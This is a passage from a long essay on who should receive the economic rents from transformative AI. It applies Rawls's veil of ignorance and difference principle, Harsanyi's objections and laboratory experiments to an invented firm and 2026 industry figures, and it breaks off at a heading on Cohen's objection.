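# Who Should Get the Gains from Transformative AI: Rawls, Luck Egalitarianism and Nozick's Entitlement Theory

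## What counts as a rent from transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy about as deeply as the industrial revolution did, for instance by doing most of the work that people now do for pay. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, use the term more narrowly, for machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work, including physical work. They expect such machines to shift income from wage earners to owners of capital, though they allow that demand for some human work may survive. Whether the owners may keep that income is a question of distributive justice, the part of political philosophy concerned with who should have what.

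Three positions have shaped the modern debate on distributive justice. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities must benefit the people who have least. Luck egalitarians, who have written mostly since the 1980s, object to inequalities that come from luck and accept many that come from people's own choices. Robert Nozick replied to Rawls in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people may keep whatever they acquired justly or received from a willing giver, however unequal the result. These philosophers disagree about what economists call rent, a kind of income that AI companies could earn on a very large scale.

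### Rent, profit and the benefit to users

Economic rent is income above the minimum needed to bring a resource, skill or investment into use. Suppose the owner of an oil well would pump at any price above $30 a barrel, which includes a reasonable return on the cost of drilling. If oil sells at $80, the owner earns a rent of $50 on each barrel.

Rent is usually smaller than accounting profit, which is a company's revenue minus wages, materials and interest. Accounting profit doesn't subtract the return the owners could have earned by investing their own money elsewhere, or the extra return they require for taking a risk. Korinek and Lockwood define the normal return as the return just high enough to induce an investment, given its risk, and count only the excess as rent. A company can therefore report a healthy profit and earn no rent.

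The benefit to users is separate from any rent the developer earns. Someone who would have paid up to $50 to have a contract translated, and who gets the translation from an AI system for ten cents, is better off by $49.90, a gain economists call consumer surplus. None of it appears in the developer's accounts, and a technology can greatly benefit its users while its makers barely cover their costs.

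Economists distinguish rent from normal return because taxing them has different effects. If a government taxes the normal return, people stop making some investments because they no longer look worthwhile. If it taxes only the rent, the investments still go ahead, and Korinek and Lockwood conclude that such a tax does not reduce efficiency. The same would hold for a windfall clause, a firm's binding advance promise to give away a set share of extremely large profits, as long as the promise covered only rent. This efficiency argument does not settle who ought to have the money.

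Rent from an AI model should be measured from the time investors decide to fund it. Once the model exists, its owner would sell access at any price above the cost of running it, so nearly all the profit looks like rent. But investors would not have funded the model without expecting part of that profit, which economists call a quasi-rent. A government could take the quasi-rent once without losing any output, but fewer people would then be willing to fund the next model.

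### How a developer could earn rents, and lose them

In a market that anyone can enter, rents do not last, because high earnings attract imitators who cut prices until the surplus is gone. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) argue that competition likewise pushes expected rents from AI innovation down to zero when anyone can compete to innovate. When something restricts entry, the successful firms collect what they call innovator rents, payoffs above the cost of innovating. Scarce research talent is one such restriction, and the people who have it can collect a rent of their own.

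Chips are another source of rent. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told US regulators in a filing that "customer demand exceeds available compute" (computing capacity), according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Anthropic also said that the $5 billion of capacity it had secured through short-term commitments cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A shortage like this pays whoever already holds the chips. That may be a developer that signed a long contract early, but it may equally be the chip designer or the data center's owner.

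Scale lowers the cost per user because training a model is expensive and running a copy is cheap. If a model costs $10 billion to train and one cent per query to run, its average cost is $1.01 per query over 10 billion queries and two cents over a trillion. A newcomer with few customers cannot match the bigger firm's price without losing money.

A lead over rivals matters most when customers see the products as near substitutes. If two firms can each do a job at a cost of $10, they undercut each other until the price is about $10 and neither earns a rent. If one of them finds a way to do the job for $4, it can charge slightly less than $10, take all the customers and earn a rent of almost $6 on each job. This lasts only until the other firm catches up, which a patent or other legal protection can delay. Legislators decide how long patents last, and Korinek and Stiglitz list shorter patents,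 competition policy and public funding of research among the ways to reduce innovator rents.

Rivals who catch up erode all of these advantages, and so do open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An open model nearly as good as the best one limits what the best model's owner can charge, because customers can switch to it and pay only for computing.

This pressure shows in falling prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it might cut further, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). But price cuts do not prove that rents are shrinking. OpenAI said its cuts had increased usage, and a firm whose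 costs fall as fast as its prices can earn more in total when usage grows.

AI developers may also not end up with the rents. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if machines can reproduce labor without limit, growth will be limited by some other factor that nobody can reproduce, such as land, and the gains will go to its owners. This result depends on strong assumptions and describes the long run, and their paper does not estimate how large AI rents are today.

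### The sample firm

Rent, normal returns and luck are hard to separate in real companies, so this section uses an invented company with fixed numbers, called the sample firm. It has built transformative AI and makes a profit of $3 trillion a year. Gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, is $150 trillion, so the firm's profit is 2% of it.

Investors put $1 trillion into the firm at the start. They thought it had a one-in-four chance of success and that failure would pay them nothing. They wanted an expected return (the average over all outcomes, weighted by probability) of 10% a year, or $0.1 trillion. Since they had only a one-in-four chance of being paid, success had to promise four times as much, or $0.4 trillion a year.

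The calculation also runs the other way. A one-in-four chance of $0.4 trillion a year is worth $0.1 trillion a year on average, and to an investor who wants 10%, a stream of $0.1 trillion a year is worth $1 trillion. That is exactly what the investors paid:

0.25 × 0.4 / 0.10 = 1

The firm earns $3 trillion, and $0.4 trillion would have been enough to get it built. The other $2.6 trillion a year is rent.

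That figure depends heavily on the chance of success. With $1 trillion invested and a required return of 10%, the profit needed from success is $0.1 trillion divided by that chance. The rent is whatever remains of the $3 trillion.

| Chance of success | Yearly profit needed ($ trillion) | Rent ($ trillion) | Rent as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.1 | 2.9 | 97% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 93% |
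| 1 in 4 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 87% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 1 in 20 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 1 in 30 | 3.0 | 0 | 0% |

At odds of one in ten, the investors needed $1 trillion a year, so the rent drops to $2 trillion. At one in thirty, the rent is zero, although the firm earns the same profit. That last row could describe a race between thirty equally good firms that each spend $1 trillion, with a single winner. Together the investors have spent $30 trillion, and the winner's $3 trillion a year is a 10% return on the total. Free entry would lead to this result if firms kept entering until no rent was left.

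Odds this long do occur in other industries. ITIF's *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*, from a think tank that defends high profits as a reward for innovation, reports that only 13.8% of drugs entering clinical trials win approval in the United States, so successful drugs must pay for the failures. At those odds, the sample firm's investors would have needed about $0.72 trillion a year.

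Korinek and Lockwood warn that high realized returns may be compensation for bearing risk and not true rent. The two are hard to tell apart afterwards, because a single success reveals very little about how likely it was, and a successful firm's owners have reason to exaggerate the original risk while critics play it down. The terms on which early investors bought in are better evidence, because they show what people demanded before anyone knew the outcome.

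In theory, a government can tax the rent without anyone knowing the odds that an investment will succeed. Korinek and Lockwood describe a cash-flow tax, under which a firm deducts its whole investment immediately, cannot deduct interest, and has its losses treated the same way as its gains. At a rate of 50%, the government in effect pays half of the sample firm's $1 trillion investment and later takes half of its $3 trillion a year. The investors put in half as much and get back half as much, so the bet is as attractive as before. But the government must also pay its half of the projects that fail, and Korinek and Lockwood think this equal treatment of losses and gains is difficult to achieve in practice.

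The sample firm's numbers are also simplified by treating profits as starting at once and never ending. If the investors had expected only ten years of profits, they would have required about $0.65 trillion a year if the firm succeeded, instead of $0.4 trillion.

### Who profits now

The big profits are now in chips. NVIDIA, which designs most of its products for AI data centers, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, was 74.8%, so it sold its products for about four times what they cost to make. Net income was $65.3 billion. Four quarters like that would total about $261 billion, less than a tenth of the sample firm's profit.

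A company probably could not sustain a margin like NVIDIA's in a market that competitors could freely enter, so much of that margin is likely rent. But some of it is a return on risky investments NVIDIA made years ago, when few people could have known how much AI developers would spend on its chips.

Anthropic, by contrast, made an operating loss of $567 million in the three months to the end of September, on revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term compute, but its costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, it made an operating profit with a margin of 15%, down from 19% the quarter before. Price reductions and discounts took about $600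 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes and is a poor guide to how the business is doing.

So one of the leading developers is not yet earning a visible rent, but investors are betting that it will. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after a sale that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). An investor who pays that price and wants a 10% annual return is counting on average profits of about $150 billion a year. Buyers' estimates changed considerably before the sale. The Paypers reported that prospective buyers had put the company's fair value at up to $2 trillion in early October and were discussing $1.2 to $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell in November.

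The share price complicates any argument about what "the owners" should keep. If Anthropic later earns large rents, people who bought at the listing will have paid for most of them in advance and may make only a normal return. Much of the gain will have gone to earlier shareholders, including the seven founders, whose combined stake of about 10% was worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price.

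### What innovators have usually kept

Past innovators kept a much smaller share of the value they created than these figures might suggest. Using US data for 1948 to 2001, the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators capture about 2.2% of the total social surplus from their innovations. He found that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. ITIF cites the figure to argue that consumers gain the most from risky investment.

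If the sample firm's rent of $2.6 trillion a year were 2.2% of the value it created, the share in Nordhaus's estimate, that value would be about $118 trillion a year, nearly four fifths of gross world product. Transformative AI might be worth that much. If not, the firm must be keeping a far larger share than innovators did in Nordhaus's data, which is possible if chips, scale and a long lead keep rivals away. His figure is an average over a whole economy and half a century, so it does not rule out an exception.

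Even if users gained many times more than the owners, $2.6 trillion a year would still be rent, meaning money that did not have to be paid to anyone for the firm to exist. Rawls asks which rules for sharing this rent people would accept if they did not know whether they would own the firm or lose their job to it. Luck egalitarians ask how much of it came from the owners' choices and how much from good fortune that others never had a chance at. Nozick asks only whether the owners acquired the firm and its earnings justly. If they did, the size of the rent gives nobody else a claim to it.

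## Choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance

The sample firm's owners would favor rules that let them keep its rent, while people who lost their jobs to its AI would want the rent taxed. Rawls wanted a way to choose rules that does not depend on who is choosing. He proposed the original position, an imagined meeting at which people agree on the basic rules of their society. They meet behind a veil of ignorance, so none of them knows who they will be once the meeting ends.

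### What the veil hides

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagines people choosing rules without knowing their class, their talents, what they want out of life, or even whether they are cautious or like taking risks. They also don't know how rich their society is or which generation they belong to. They do know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, so they could know that a new technology can shift income from workers to owners without knowing which group they belong to.

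Each person wants as much as possible of what Rawls calls primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life. They take no interest in one another's welfare and feel no envy. Since nobody knows which interests are their own, each person has to consider everybody's.

The veil also rules out bargaining, because people who don't know what would favor them can't hold out for a better deal. Rawls contrasts this with the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's analysis of two musicians who must divide up their evenings. Matthew plays the trumpet and would rather both played at once than neither. Luke plays the piano and would rather neither played than both. Matthew can therefore make the stronger threat, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls objects that being able to make a worse nuisance does not entitle anyone to a larger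 share.

The meeting is hypothetical, and Ronald Dworkin objected that only actual agreements can bind people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* answers that Rawls used the meeting to work out what people's existing convictions about fairness commit them to, not to create new obligations. People who think that class and talent should not decide the rules have a reason to accept rules chosen by people who don't know their own class or talents, but those who reject that starting point, as Nozick does, do not.

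### Three worlds and one veil

Suppose 100 people must choose one of three worlds to live in, and nobody knows which of the 100 places they will occupy.

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of one person | $50 million | $100,000 | $20 million |
| Income of each of the other 99 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $98,000 |
| Average income | $519,800 | $100,000 | $297,020 |
| Average utility (logarithm of income) | 9.98 | 11.51 | 11.55 |

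Someone who wants the most money on average picks World A and accepts a 99% chance of living on $20,000. Someone who follows maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is best, picks World B.

There is a less extreme way to choose. An extra $1,000 usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and economists often represent this by measuring utility, or how well off a person is, with the logarithm of income. Each doubling of income then adds the same amount. With one chance in 100 of being the rich person, the expected utility of World C is

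0.01 × ln(20,000,000) + 0.99 × ln(98,000) = 11.55

World C's expected utility is higher than World B's 11.51 and World A's 9.98. Someone with this utility function would value World C as much as an income of about $103,400 received with certainty.

All of these people are behind the same veil. None of them knows whether they would get the $50 million in World A, so none can vote for it for that reason. Their choice still depends on the rule they use and on assumptions about risk. If utility is minus one divided by income, which describes a more cautious person, World C is worth only about $99,000 and World B is again the best choice.

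The choice between B and C is also less stark if people can transfer money. If the rich person in World C gave the others $3,000 each, they would each have $101,000 and the rich person would still have $19.7 million. Followers of all three rules would prefer that to World B. The conflict remains only if the transfer would prevent anyone from making the fortune, and a tax only on rent would not do that.

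### Rawls's reasons for maximin

In Rawls's first argument for his principles, which does not rely on maximin, people who don't know their place in society would start with equal shares and then allow inequalities that make everyone better off. Those who gain least have a veto, which leads to the difference principle, the rule that inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

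He then compares this reasoning with maximin, which is how someone would choose if an enemy were going to assign them their place in society, though he doesn't think people should imagine such an enemy. He argues that maximin makes sense when people have no reliable way to estimate the odds, care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee themselves, and face alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. He does not recommend it for ordinary decisions.

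Rawls thinks the original position comes close to meeting all these conditions. People behind the veil cannot even list the societies they might live in, let alone say how likely each one is. His principles, which also protect equal liberties and fair opportunity, would secure them a satisfactory minimum, so they have little reason to gamble for more. They must also be able to justify their choice to their descendants. A society that aims to maximize utility might take away some people's liberty if others gained enough from it. In later work Rawls gave the missing odds a minor role and relied mostly on the satisfactory minimum and the danger of intolerable outcomes.

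These reasons count against World A if $20,000 is too little to live on decently. They count much less against World C, since few people would find $98,000 intolerable when the alternative is $100,000. Rawls discusses a similar objection, that it seems strange for the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny.

Rawls replies that such cases do not arise in practice. In a competitive economy with open opportunities, he expects high incomes to cover the costs of training or meet the needs of organizations, and to fall as the supply of educated people grows. But the sample firm's rent covers no such costs, and scarce chips or a long lead over competitors could protect it for years. His reply depends on facts about the economy that transformative AI might change.

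### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device in the 1950s, before Rawls's first paper on it, and concluded that people would choose the society with the highest average utility. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he argues that maximin leads to absurd decisions. He says that nobody who took the rule seriously could cross a street. He also describes a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, which they must fly to. Because the plane might crash, under maximin they must take the dull job, however small the risk.

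He makes the same complaint about the difference principle. Suppose a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the healthy patient would benefit far more. (Rawls might answer that he designed the principle for a society's basic institutions and not for a doctor's choice between two patients.)

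Harsanyi's alternative is to have each person assume an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place, including having that person's tastes, and then maximize expected utility. With n people whose utilities are u₁ to uₙ, the expected utility is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

which is simply the average utility of the society. Rawls accepts this derivation, and also accepts that equal chances would be a reasonable assumption if people behind the veil used probabilities. But he denies that they should use probabilities when they have no evidence for them.

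Harsanyi thinks people behind the veil can't avoid assigning probabilities. Someone who chooses between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses acts as if the outcome they bet on were at least 50% likely. Similarly, someone who follows maximin acts as if they were almost certain to end up in the worst position. In the three-worlds example, a person with logarithmic utility who picks World B over World C acts as if their chance of being the rich person were below 0.4%, though one person in 100 is rich.

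This argument shows that a consistent chooser behaves as if they had some probabilities in mind, but not that those probabilities should be equal. To justify equal probabilities, Harsanyi appeals either to the principle that possibilities nobody can tell apart deserve equal weight, or to the moral idea that everyone's interests count equally. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, concludes that the disagreement was always about moral ideals. On this reading, Rawls's model represents autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal concern for everyone's total welfare. That seems right, because whether 99 people should each give up $2,000 so that one person can have $20 million is a moral question that a theory of rational betting cannot answer alone.

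Rawls and Harsanyi also disagree about what a utility function measures. Economists estimate one from the risks a person is willing to take, and Rawls objects that a taste for gambling has no moral importance. Harsanyi replies that people accept bad odds when the prize matters a lot to them, so their gambles show how much they care about different goals. This affects the choice of world, because World C is best under one utility function and World B under a more risk-averse one. If the two functions differ only in willingness to gamble, that difference is a poor basis for setting 99 people's incomes.

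### What groups chose in the laboratory

Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer doubted that philosophers could work out by imagination alone which rules people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, so they ran a version of the choice as a laboratory experiment. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) reported the first results. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) gives the fullest account, covering 98 sessions with students in Canada, the United States and Poland.

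Each session had five students, who learned about four rules for distributing income:

- maximize the lowest income (Rawls's rule)
- maximize the average income
- maximize the average, but guarantee everyone a minimum, or floor
- maximize the average, but limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes

In the basic version, the students passed a test on the rules, and then each of them chose a rule four times. After each choice they drew a slip from a bag, assigning them to one of five income classes, and earned a dollar for every $10,000 of income. The slip also showed what they would have earned under the other rules. Then the five had to agree unanimously on one rule, by secret ballot, for higher stakes and without having seen the income tables. If they could not agree, the experimenters picked a table at random.

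Small stakes or talk of justice might have influenced the students, so the experimenters tried other versions. Some made the low incomes lower and the high incomes higher. Others gave students a $40 credit that they could partly lose, or removed every mention of justice from the instructions.

Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, about three in four chose the highest average with a floor, ten chose the highest average alone, and one chose Rawls's rule. When Frohlich and Oppenheimer required unanimity, every group reached it except seven in Warsaw, where the experimenters had called the vote after five minutes.

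The students wanted to protect people at the bottom without discouraging work or limiting what anyone could earn. One liked the floor because "everyone should have a certain subsistence." The philosopher R. M. Hare had already compared this attitude to insuring a house against fire, where people pay a small premium to avoid a disaster but don't give up every other gain to make the worst case as good as possible.

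But the choice of world depends on how high the floor is. Groups at the three North American universities set average floors of between about $10,300 and $11,300, and groups in Warsaw set an average floor of $19,700. A floor of $11,000 would allow all three imagined worlds, so World A would win because it has the highest average. A floor of $50,000 would select World C, and one of $100,000 would select World B. Prices have roughly tripled since the 1980s, so the North American floors would be a little over $30,000 today, enough to rule out World A.

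These experiments are weak evidence about what people would choose for their whole lives. A student who drew the lowest class lost a few dollars, nothing like the intolerable outcomes Rawls had in mind. The students also knew their own talents and ambitions, and one told the group about plans to earn a great deal after fifty. Still, the results count against the idea that people who don't know their place in society naturally turn to maximin, and later laboratory tests by other economists also found few people who follow it.

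*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with language models playing the students. The models took turns discussing the rules, then voted. Of the 33 AI groups, 29 chose the average with a floor, compared with 23 of 34 human groups. Three AI groups and seven human groups failed to agree.

The results changed with the model and the language. When Deck and colleagues used Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximize the lowest income, compared with four of 33 with American models. Human groups almost never chose this rule. When the agents' instructions were in English, 30 of 34 groups chose to maximize average income with a floor, compared with 17 of 34 when they were in Spanish. Fifteen of the groups with Spanish instructions reached no agreement.

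The agents' payoffs were only symbolic, so a bad draw had no real consequences for them. Their training data probably also included Rawls's ideas, and perhaps the original experiment. Their votes are therefore weak evidence of what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. They are more useful as a warning to anyone who plans to let AI agents divide money, because the choice of model can change which rule the agents follow.

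### When nobody yet knows who will win

The students' ignorance came from drawing slips from a bag, but people really don't know how AI will develop. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) uses this uncertainty to argue for sharing the gains from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people across the board. Nobody is sure when or where such AI will arrive, or who will build it. Most people and governments value extra wealth less as they get richer, so they would benefit from agreeing now that whoever ends up with the gains will share them. The agreement would work like insurance between real parties, unlike the hypothetical insurance market in Dworkin's theory of equality.

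Bostrom and colleagues extend the argument to power, saying that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. They also try to stay neutral between moral and political views. An owner who thinks they owe nobody anything could still accept the argument out of self-interest.

An example shows how much the argument depends on the odds. Suppose two countries each have an income of $10 trillion a year, and one of them will gain another $90 trillion a year from AI. Both have logarithmic utility. If each has an even chance of winning, each values the gamble as much as a certain income of $31.6 trillion a year. If they agree to split the gains equally, each gets $55 trillion a year, whoever wins. Now suppose one country takes the lead, and both agree on its chance of winning.

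| Leader's chance of winning | Least the other country would accept ($ trillion) | Most the leader would give up ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21.6 | 68.4 |
| 75% | 7.8 | 43.8 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 20.6 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Certain | 0 | 0 |

Once the leader's chance of winning passes about 74%, it refuses an equal split, which would cost it $45 trillion. At 99% it would give up no more than $2.3 trillion of the $90 trillion, and once it has won it has no selfish reason to share. Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If each country thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each will insist on at least $56.2 trillion, but their combined income would be only $110 trillion.

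Bostrom and colleagues admitted in 2018 that some places were less likely than others to produce advanced AI. The leaders are easier to identify now, and investors in Anthropic, for instance, are betting heavily on one of them. Waiting therefore makes an agreement based on self-interest harder to reach.

The size of the prize also matters. Suppose ten countries share the $150 trillion world economy equally, and each has a one-in-ten chance of winning the sample firm's $2.6 trillion in rent. With logarithmic utility, insurance against losing is worth only about $18 billion a year to each country, or 0.12% of its income. The argument for insurance is much stronger for the enormous gains that Bostrom and colleagues have in mind, or for individuals who could lose their whole livelihood.

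The parties must also trust that the agreement will still hold after the event it covers. A country that has just won $90 trillion a year may also have gained enough power to break its promise. Bostrom and colleagues recommend keeping institutions stable during the transition, partly so that people can make agreements like this one and rely on them.

A third country with no chance of winning would get nothing from the bargain because it has no possible winnings to offer, and the same is true of most individuals. Rawls designed the veil to remove this kind of bargaining advantage, which returns when the parties know their odds. Like Matthew with his trumpet, a country in a strong position gets better terms because of what it can do without a deal. Such an agreement may benefit everyone who signs it, but that does not make its terms fair.

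Bostrom and colleagues offer a separate argument for people who cannot bargain. They imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If building superintelligence might destroy humanity, she bears part of that risk without agreeing to it, so fairness requires that she receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. This argument covers people whom the insurance argument leaves out, but it gives a purely selfish winner no reason to pay. It also ties her share to the risk she faced, so if the technology turned out to have been safe all along, this argument alone would give her little claim to the rent.

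## What the difference principle allows AI owners to keep

Rawls argued that people behind the veil of ignorance would choose two principles for their society's basic institutions. *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls, 2001), a late restatement of his theory, gives their final wording. The first principle gives everyone the same claim to a full set of basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and the right to vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities on two conditions. The better positions must be open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity, so that people with equal talent and ambition have the same prospects whatever their social class. The inequalities must also satisfy the difference principle, which requires them to bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

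Rawls gives basic liberties strict priority over fair opportunity, and fair opportunity strict priority over the difference principle. A government therefore may not restrict basic liberties to raise incomes, even those of the poorest. The basic liberties include a right to personal property, but Gilabert (2015), in *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*, points out that they exclude private ownership of the means of production. The owners of an AI company therefore can't use the first principle, which protects basic liberties, to shield their models and data centers from taxation.

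### Who the least advantaged are

In the simplest version of the theory, the least advantaged are the people in the income class with the lowest expectations over a whole life. Suppose AI cuts a translator's income from $90,000 to $50,000, while a cleaner earns $25,000. The cleaner is among the least advantaged, despite the translator's large loss. The difference principle offers no special compensation for losing a good job. If AI pushed millions of translators and office workers below the cleaner's income, they would become the least advantaged.

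Rawls explains this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of three possible constitutions for India in 1800. Under the first, the Indians and the British would each get 100 units of primary goods. Under the second, the Indians would get 120 and the British 110, and under the third, the Indians would get 115 and the British 140. The difference principle selects the third because its worst-off group gets 115, more than under the other two, although the Indians would do better under the second. Rawls replies that the principle protects whoever is worst off, not any named group. By the same reasoning, translators could not reject an economy with AI just because they would be richer without it. They would have to show that the poorest people, whoever they were, would also be better off without it.

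### Talents as a common asset

Rawls thinks three kinds of luck shape people's lives: the class they start in, the abilities they are born with, and good or bad fortune later on. He calls these morally arbitrary because nobody has done anything to deserve them. An AI researcher did not earn a gift for mathematics, or the luck of starting a career just as computing power became cheap enough to train large models.

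He concludes that people should regard the distribution of talents as a common asset. This does not mean that society owns anyone's abilities. Rawls says that people own their own talents, and that the common asset is the variety among them, which lets people achieve more together than they could alone, as the players in an orchestra do. Talented people may gain from their luck if they use it in ways that also help those with less. (Nozick replied that people can be entitled to what their talents earn without deserving the talents.)

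Rawls also rejects a tax on ability itself, because it would force gifted people into high-paying jobs to pay the tax and so violate their basic liberties. A brilliant programmer is free to teach piano instead. If a society wants such people to build AI, it has to offer them terms they will accept.

People who accept the offer and do the work are entitled to what they were promised under the rules. Rawls recognizes no entitlement that exists before the rules, so how much AI owners may keep depends on what they would be promised under just rules.

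### From incentives to rents

Rawls draws a curve that starts at equal pay for everyone and shows how the pay of the less advantaged changes as the pay of the more advantaged rises. At first both rise, because higher pay leads more people to train for difficult jobs and take on responsibility, which increases output. Past a certain point, extra pay for the more advantaged leaves the others with less. The difference principle requires society to stop at that point, the top of the curve.

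Rent is income beyond the point where paying AI owners more helps the least advantaged, because the work and investment would have happened without it. An owner can justify an incentive by what it achieves for the least advantaged, but cannot justify rent that way.

The sample firm's investors needed $0.4 trillion a year if the firm succeeded. The table shows what happens under different rules when everyone knows the rule before investing.

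| Owners may keep ($ trillion a year) | Do investors fund the firm? | Available for others if it succeeds ($ trillion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 0 |
| 0.4 | Yes | 2.6 |
| 1.0 | Yes | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | Yes | 0 |

The second rule is best for the least advantaged. Rawls applied the difference principle within a single society rather than across the whole world, so suppose the 100 million poorest people in the firm's country shared the $2.6 trillion. Each would receive $26,000 a year.

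But a government that aims for exactly $0.4 trillion is taking a risk, because a slightly lower limit means that nobody funds the firm. Suppose officials think the chance of success is either one in four or one in ten. At one in ten, investors need $1 trillion. A limit of $1 trillion attracts them in either case, while a limit of $0.4 trillion attracts them only at the better odds. If p is the officials' confidence that the odds are one in four, the stricter limit raises more revenue on average only when

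0.25 × 2.6 × p > 0.25 × 2.0 × p + 0.10 × 2.0 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be above about 57%. If the firm would also help poor people through cheaper goods and medicine, officials should be surer still before choosing the stricter limit. If it would cost many of them their jobs, losing the firm matters less. Rawls does not think justice requires endless growth, and he allows for a just society whose economy has stopped growing.

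Rawls expected competition to prevent the largest rents. In *Justice as Fairness* he worries that doctors might restrict entry to their profession to push up fees, and says that institutions in a just society would stop them. Opera singers don't worry him, even though scarcity raises their pay, because there are so few of them and "they work hard and spread joy." The founders of AI companies are also few, but their companies could earn rents large enough to matter to everyone. Rawls adds that if competition failed and nobody could repair it, people might have to reconsider the difference principle.

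### When the rule comes too late

Suppose instead that the sample firm succeeds under a law that lets it keep everything, and the government then announces that it will take $2.6 trillion a year. The firm would keep operating, and its first investors would still have the $0.4 trillion they originally needed, but some of them may have sold their shares.

At a 10% return, a firm that earns $3 trillion a year is worth $30 trillion. An early investor might have paid $10 billion for 1% of the firm and sold it to a pension fund for $300 billion the day before the announcement. The fund expected $30 billion a year, an ordinary return, but will now get $4 billion a year, so its stake is worth $40 billion. A stake of that value would have been enough to justify the early investor's gamble, so the other $260 billion of the price was rent. The early investor keeps that rent, and the pension fund bears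 the loss.

The late rule also affects the next firm. If its investors think there is a 50% chance that the government will take all the profits after a success, they will want $0.8 trillion a year from the outcome where it takes nothing, twice what the sample firm's investors needed.

Rawls also considers surprise rules unfair. He compares background rules such as taxes to the basketball draft, in which the weakest teams choose new players first. Teams know about the draft before the season and plan for it. In the same way, he says, the difference principle respects the legitimate expectations that people form under publicly known rules.

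This protects owners less than it might seem, because Rawls assumes that the rules creating these expectations are just. If a society has never taxed rent properly, its owners can claim that they relied on the law, but not that just rules entitled them to the rent. Rawls wrote mainly about societies that already follow his principles, and he does not settle how much such reliance should count in other societies.

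A tax announced early might discourage very little innovation. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that Bill Gates would probably not have worked significantly less if he had known from the start that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion. They think that taxing the winners afterwards in winner-take-all markets may discourage people even less. These claims seem plausible for one person's effort, but investors who put $1 trillion into a project with a one-in-four chance of success will look closely at how much they may keep.

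### Windfalls for owners who built nothing

AI could also enrich people who took no part in developing it. Korinek and Stiglitz model an economy in which machines are perfect substitutes for workers. Output depends on capital K and on total labor, which is the sum of human labor H and machine labor M:

Y = F(K, H + M)

When someone adds a machine that does workers' jobs, labor becomes more plentiful and wages fall. Capital becomes relatively scarcer, so its owners earn more. For a small increase in machine labor, capital's gain exactly equals the loss to existing labor.

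Suppose output is the square root of K × (H + M), with 100 units of capital (K), 100 workers (H) and no machines (M). Output is 100, and workers and capital owners each get 50. Now add 100 machines. Output rises to 141.4, of which workers get 35.4, the machines' owners 35.4 and the owners of the old capital 70.7. The workers lose 14.6, and the owners of the old capital gain 20.7 without doing anything.

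A transfer of 14.6 from these owners would restore the workers' income and still leave the owners better off than before. The difference principle could require more, since none of the 20.7 was needed to create the old capital. Korinek and Stiglitz caution that the government must be able to tell old capital from new. A tax that also fell on new capital would discourage people from building it, and in their simplest model new capital eventually brings wages back up.

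They do not regard such transfers as interference with an efficient market. If people could have bought insurance against AI before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators, the winners would now be paying the losers. Nobody could buy that insurance, so a tax takes its place. Even ideal insurance would leave the winners some of their gains, because innovators who kept none of them would have little reason to make an effort.

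### Cohen's objection

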